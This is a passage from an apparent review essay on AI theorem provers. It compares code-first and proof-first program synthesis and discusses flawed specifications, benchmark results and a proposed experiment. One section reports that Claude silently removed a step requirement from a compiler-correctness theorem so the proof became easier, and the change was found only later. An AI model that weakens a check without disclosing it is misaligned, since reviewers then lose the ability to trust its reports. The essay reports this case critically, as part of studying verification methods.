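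Xena treats Axiom's proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is plausible for a classification, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. The proof is less likely to reveal a mistake that makes the list too broad, since the weaker theorem would still have a proof.

### Testing the specification

Several methods can find mistakes in a specification before anyone relies on the witness.

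We can sample the extracted program by running it on a few inputs and comparing the outputs with what we wanted. One sample exposes the empty-list sorter or the Goldbach pair, but rare errors are harder to find this way. Sampling also requires an input that satisfies the precondition. We can ask the prover to supply one as a witness that the precondition can be satisfied. For mathd_algebra_275, it could not have done so, because no x makes 1 = 1/5 true.

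**Wrong answers.** We can also test the specification on outputs it should reject. If it accepts [] as a sorted copy of [3, 1, 3], it is too weak. This test doesn't require a proof or a program that meets the specification, so we can run it before the prover starts.

**Proving the negation** of a statement shows that either the statement misstates the intended claim or the claim itself is false. This would catch Xena's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is true. For statements that are too weak, a surprisingly easy proof is a better warning. Browning and colleagues invite their AI auditors to test special cases and to look for a disproof or an unexpectedly simple proof.

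For sorting numbers, we can require a proof that each input has only one valid output. The full specification passes this test, but the weak one fails because both [] and [0] are sorted. However, many good specifications allow several answers, as Goldbach's conjecture does for 20. A bad specification, such as "the output is the empty list", can also have a unique answer.

Zhu suggested disabling whole-number division when an AI system writes the statement. Lean would then have rejected the faulty exponent in mathd_algebra_275. A similar ban on natural-number subtraction would have stopped Karazoupis's trick.

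Two people can write the specification independently, and a prover can then try to show that the two versions are equivalent. Suppose one writes p + q = n and the other writes (p + q) − n = 0. The values p = q = 3 and n = 20 satisfy only the second, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0. If both people assume that 1/4 means a quarter, when natural-number division rounds it down to 0, they will agree on the wrong statement.

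Kallel and El Louadi argue that no method of this kind can remove the need for human judgment. To compare a formal statement with an intention mechanically, we would have to formalize the intention, and someone would then have to check that formalization. This is true, but a second author or auditor can still find mistakes that the first one missed. The AI audits of the 50 theorem statements found eleven mistakes after human review, and nobody had found another between the statements' release in August and early October. By then, provers had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of the 50, which makes it unlikely that those 40 are too strong.

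### Specifications written by AI

If a learned system writes both the specification and the proof, it can make the task easier for itself, even by accident. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six language models write specifications in Rocq. The models received a description and a working program for each of 164 short programming problems.

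To pass, a specification had to compile, accept every correct example and reject ten wrong ones. Each problem had an average of 756 correct examples. Yang and colleagues produced the wrong ones by making small changes to the working programs and keeping outputs that differed from the right answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems (28.05%), and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on two (1.22%).

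These scores probably understate how good the specifications were, because an AI prover had to prove that each one accepted the correct examples, and it often failed even when the specification was sound. On specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the prover succeeded for only 50 of the 164 problems (30.49%), barely more than for Gemini's. Invalid Rocq code was a more common problem than misunderstanding the task. Gemini's specifications compiled for 128 problems and DeepSeek's for 13. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

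The test for weak specifications was less strict. A model first judged whether a specification accepted a wrong example, and attempted a proof only if it thought so. Every specification that accepted all the correct examples also passed this test, but a weak one could have passed because the model misjudged it. For a sorting specification, a person can check without the model's judgment by working out from the definitions whether [] counts as a sorted copy of [3, 1, 3].

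## Has AI-written code been checked this way?

Since 2025, AI systems have written many programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Hardly any of these programs were extracted from a proof that an output exists. In code-first work, the AI writes a program f and then proves that f(x) meets the specification for every valid input x. In proof-first work, it proves that every valid input x has an output y that meets the specification, and extraction turns the proof into a program. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, treats proof-first work as the basis of the field's older, logical tradition.

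There is little logical difference between writing the program first and writing the proof first. If we have a program f and a proof that it is correct, we can prove that an output exists for input x by using f(x) as the witness. Conversely, a constructive existence proof that keeps its witness as data already contains such a program and its correctness proof. In practice, a code-first author designs the program directly, while a proof-first author gets whatever program the proof contains.

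### Why most work is code-first

One reason is speed. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that has to find the one number that occurs once in a list where every other number occurs twice. The paper's program takes each entry in turn and counts how often it occurs in the whole list. If the list has a million and one entries and the single number comes last, this takes about a trillion comparisons. A faster program combines all the entries with "exclusive or", a bitwise operation under which two equal numbers cancel out, so only the single number is left after about a million steps.

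To get a fast program, a code-first author can write it directly but then has to prove that the cancellation works. A proof-first author has to use the cancellation inside the proof to find the number, because a proof that counts to find the number yields a program that also counts.

Code-first work also suits existing programs and the languages people already use. Programmers can test and time a Rust program with their usual tools before anyone tries to prove anything about it. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes AI agents that proved every theorem in a benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Lean's kernel checked all the proofs. It is still unclear how well this would work on customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

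Code-first work can leave a gap between the program and the theorem. A Lean theorem about a Rust program is about a Lean description of that program, so if the description is wrong, the theorem may not hold for the code that runs. Proof-first work avoids this gap because the program comes from the proof. Code-first work also avoids it if the AI writes the program in the proof assistant's own language, since the theorem is then about the function itself. Either way, we still have to trust the extraction or compilation that follows.

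### From half the theorems to nine in ten

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) tested five models on two Rocq projects: hs-to-coq, which translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems. People had already written the programs and theorems, so the models only had to supply proofs. They got one attempt at each theorem and no feedback from Rocq.

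OpenAI's o4-mini did best on hs-to-coq, proving 97 of 187 theorems (51.9%). On Verdi, it tied for best with GPT-4o, each proving 177 of 579 (30.6%). When the prompt left out the rest of the file and the definitions that a proof relied on, no model proved more than 8% of the Verdi theorems. Some of the longer proofs that the models wrote for Verdi were identical to the originals, so the models may have memorized them.

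Newer systems do much better, though on different theorems. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the project for useful lemmas, rewrites its proof and reads Rocq's error messages. In one run, using DeepSeek-v4-flash, it proved 91 of 100 theorems sampled from open-source Rocq projects, at a cost of one or two cents per attempt. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.4, proved 96 of the 100 when given ten attempts at each.

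Most of these theorems are fairly easy, since 89 of the 100 have human proofs of at most 30 steps. But RAIN proved 9 of the 11 with longer proofs within ten attempts. It also proved 98 of 100 theorems from a project that first appeared online after the model's release, so memorization can't explain the improvement.

### Proofs for given programs

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prove in Lean that a given program meets a given specification. The model splits each theorem into lemmas and then proves them. A false lemma can make the theorem look easy, because anything follows from a false statement. The system therefore tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the split if any lemma fails. Between 32% and 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark, ended with a discarded split.

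| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the programs | Theorems proved | Theorems shown to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | The benchmark | 68.8% | 23 |
| Clever | 161 | GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 10 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 14 |

Over all 427 tasks, the model proved 62.0% of the theorems. The best rival system proved 23.8%, but the systems used different amounts of computation, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

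Random testing showed that at least 47 of the theorems were false by finding, for each one, an input for which the program's output broke the specification. Of these, 24 came from the 238 tasks for which GPT-5.2 had written the program, even though Li and colleagues had checked those programs by hand.

Either the program or the specification could be at fault, but a later result on Verina points to the programs. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote both the programs and the proofs and completed 176 of the 189 tasks, so at most 13 of the specifications are impossible to meet. If both teams used the same version of Verina, at least 10 of the 23 false theorems had a faulty program.

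Li and colleagues accept proofs that use Lean's three usual axioms, including choice. This is harmless in code-first work, as their proof for the single-number program shows. In one lemma, the model proves by contradiction that some number in the list occurs exactly once. The lemma is an existence claim, but the program finds the number by counting rather than getting it from the lemma.

*P³* (2026) reports that planning a program and its proof together raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on Verina from 68.8% to 74.6%. Whole repositories remain harder than single functions. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects, and the best agent completed 27 of them. It met more than 80% of the individual specifications but often missed facts that several parts of a project depended on.

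### A proof for one stage of a compiler

One stage of the CertiRocq compiler gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it turns f(g(x)) into "let r = g(x) in f(r)". In February 2026, Paraskevopoulou reported on using Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, to prove this stage correct. The stage already existed, so the AI had to write only the proof. Human experts had previously spent several months proving a related stage correct.

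Paraskevopoulou first asked Claude to finish a partial proof of about 1,200 lines. Claude made some progress and then kept repeating similar failed attempts. It did much better when it started again with the human proof of the related stage as a template. The new proof took about 96 hours and has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the template.

Claude sometimes worked for hours without supervision, but the project needed an expert. Paraskevopoulou divided the work into phases, chose which case to tackle next, explained some steps in plain language, reviewed the results and, near the end, corrected two tactic calls by hand. Nobody logged the human hours, so we don't know how much expert time the method saved.

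The review turned out to be necessary. The plan included proving that if the original program runs forever, the compiled one does too. The standard method requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the original, but here it can take fewer, such as two instead of three. Claude found this problem and explained it in a comment, but it had also removed the step requirement from the theorem without saying so, which made the theorem easier to prove. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem. The finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

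Zhou and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any proof whose theorem statement has changed. This check works when a person has set the statement in advance. In the CertiRocq experiment, Claude also drafted the statements, so a person had to judge whether they were right.

### Programs that were extracted and run

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 built a whole program, an interpreter for 47 RISC-V processor instructions, from a written description. Within 30 minutes and without human help, it wrote the interpreter in Rocq, stated and proved properties of it, and extracted it to C++. The Rocq code has 1,859 lines and the extracted C++ has 2,848, with another 88 lines of unverified C++ for input and output.

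The interpreter passed all 265 tests, which the AI had also written, and ran on 98 million automatically generated inputs over 12 hours without crashing or hanging. The same agent failed to finish within 30 minutes when it used Dafny, a language that leaves most of the proving to an automatic solver. Fang and Xiong think this is because Rocq shows exactly which step remains unproved, while the solver just timed out. They ran each version only once.

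No person reviewed the specifications, and some mostly repeat the code. For example, one theorem gives a formula for the new address after an instruction that jumps to a computed address. The program computes the address with the same formula and the same helper functions, so the theorem would still hold if the helper that extends a 12-bit number to 32 bits were wrong. Another theorem, which states that the address is always even, is a more independent check, but it wouldn't catch that error either.

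Fang and Xiong give no running times. The interpreter stores memory as a list of addresses and values, which is convenient for proofs but may be slow to search.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the speed of code written by AI agents. The agents built key-value stores, which are simple databases spread over several machines, from seven human-written specifications. One specification requires that users always see their own earlier changes. The agents wrote the Rocq code and its proof together in small steps. The system extracted each candidate to OCaml, timed it on a cluster of five virtual machines and used the results to guide the next design. It could do this before the proof was complete because the program already existed as a function.

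The system met all seven specifications, taking an average of 6.8 hours and $106 for each. Codex and Claude Code, with the same prompt and budget, each met two. The resulting stores matched or beat the expert-written versions, and one had three times the throughput of a published verified store.

These two projects extracted their programs from Rocq, but both are code-first. The AI wrote the functions explicitly and then proved theorems about them.

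### Does an inefficient proof matter?

Bayazıt and colleagues argue that verification is a good use for AI because proofs are "not computational". They write that an inefficient proof does little harm compared with an inefficient program.

In code-first work, the length of a proof doesn't affect how fast the program runs. CertiRocq, for example, compiles a program equally fast whether the proof about one of its stages is 5,000 lines long or 8,000. But a longer proof takes more time to check and leaves more to repair when the code changes. During the CertiRocq experiment, Claude had to recompile the whole file after every fix, which took a lot of time.

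The argument fails for proof-first work. The slow square root program and the Nijmegen group's program for polynomial roots, which ran for a week without producing an answer, both came from valid proofs. However, extraction erases the part of a proof that shows the output is correct, so only inefficiency in the part that finds the output ends up in the program.

A proof from the 2025 study illustrates the difference. The theorem states that if we have correct equality tests for two types, the corresponding test for pairs is correct too. Rocq's standard library treats a claim of this form as data, so its proof is also a small program that checks whether two pairs are equal. The human proof compares the second components only when the first ones are equal. DeepSeek R1 found a shorter proof, which Bayazıt and colleagues single out for praise, but it always compares both components. If we translated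 each proof into a program step by step, the shorter proof would give the slower program. This doesn't matter in the study, which only requires a correct proof.

### The missing experiment

Searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no case in which a learned prover proved that an output exists and someone extracted the program and ran it. So there are no published figures for the correctness, speed or failure rate of such programs, although unpublished work may exist.

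Several projects come close. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) describes a mode of the theorem prover Vampire that builds a program while proving that every input has a suitable output. The program comes from the proof, but Vampire finds that proof with a search method designed by people rather than with a trained AI model.

*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) describes TyFlow, a learned system that proves a program of a given type exists and extracts the program from the proof. The proof guarantees only the program's type, so a sorting function that always returns the empty list could still pass.

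In *Case study* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved a set of Prolog exercises and proved, among other things, that its programs terminate and that an answer exists and is unique. The existence proofs were about programs it had already written.

### How to compare the two approaches

A fair comparison would run the same prover on the same specifications twice, once code-first and once proof-first. Verina and AlgoVeri could supply the tasks. In the proof-first runs, the prover would have to produce a definition that contains its witness and compiles. People would write hidden tests from each task's plain-language description, without looking at the formal specification. The experiment would measure how many programs pass the tests, how their running time grows with input size, and what each attempt costs.

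Some of the specifications should contain deliberate errors. For sorting, we might expect results like these:

| Error in the specification | Code-first | Proof-first |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input | An ordinary sorting program, so nobody notices the error | A program that returns the empty list |
| It has a precondition that no list meets | An ordinary sorting program, with a proof that ignores it | A program that could return anything |
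| It requires each number to be larger than the one before | No proof, because [3, 1, 3] has no valid output | No proof, for the same reason |

If these guesses are right, code-first work gives better programs when the specification is too weak, while proof-first work makes the weakness easier to see. The reason would be that a code-first prover bases its program on what sorting programs normally do, whatever the specification requires. Researchers could test this explanation by including the plain-language description in half the runs and giving the other half only the formal specification, with neutral names in place of words like "sort".

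A proof-first prover could also write an ordinary sorting function inside its proof and use its output as the witness. This is legitimate, but it makes the two approaches nearly the same, so the experiment should count how often it happens.

An experiment would also need enough altered specifications. If users noticed the error in 50% of cases with one approach and 70% with the other, the experiment would need about 93 altered specifications for each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards.

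In a third set of runs, the prover could write Rust programs and prove theorems about Lean descriptions of them. The experimenters would plant errors in some of the descriptions and count how many wrong programs still came with an accepted proof. That count would show how often a mismatch between a program and its description lets a wrong program through, which extraction is supposed to prevent.
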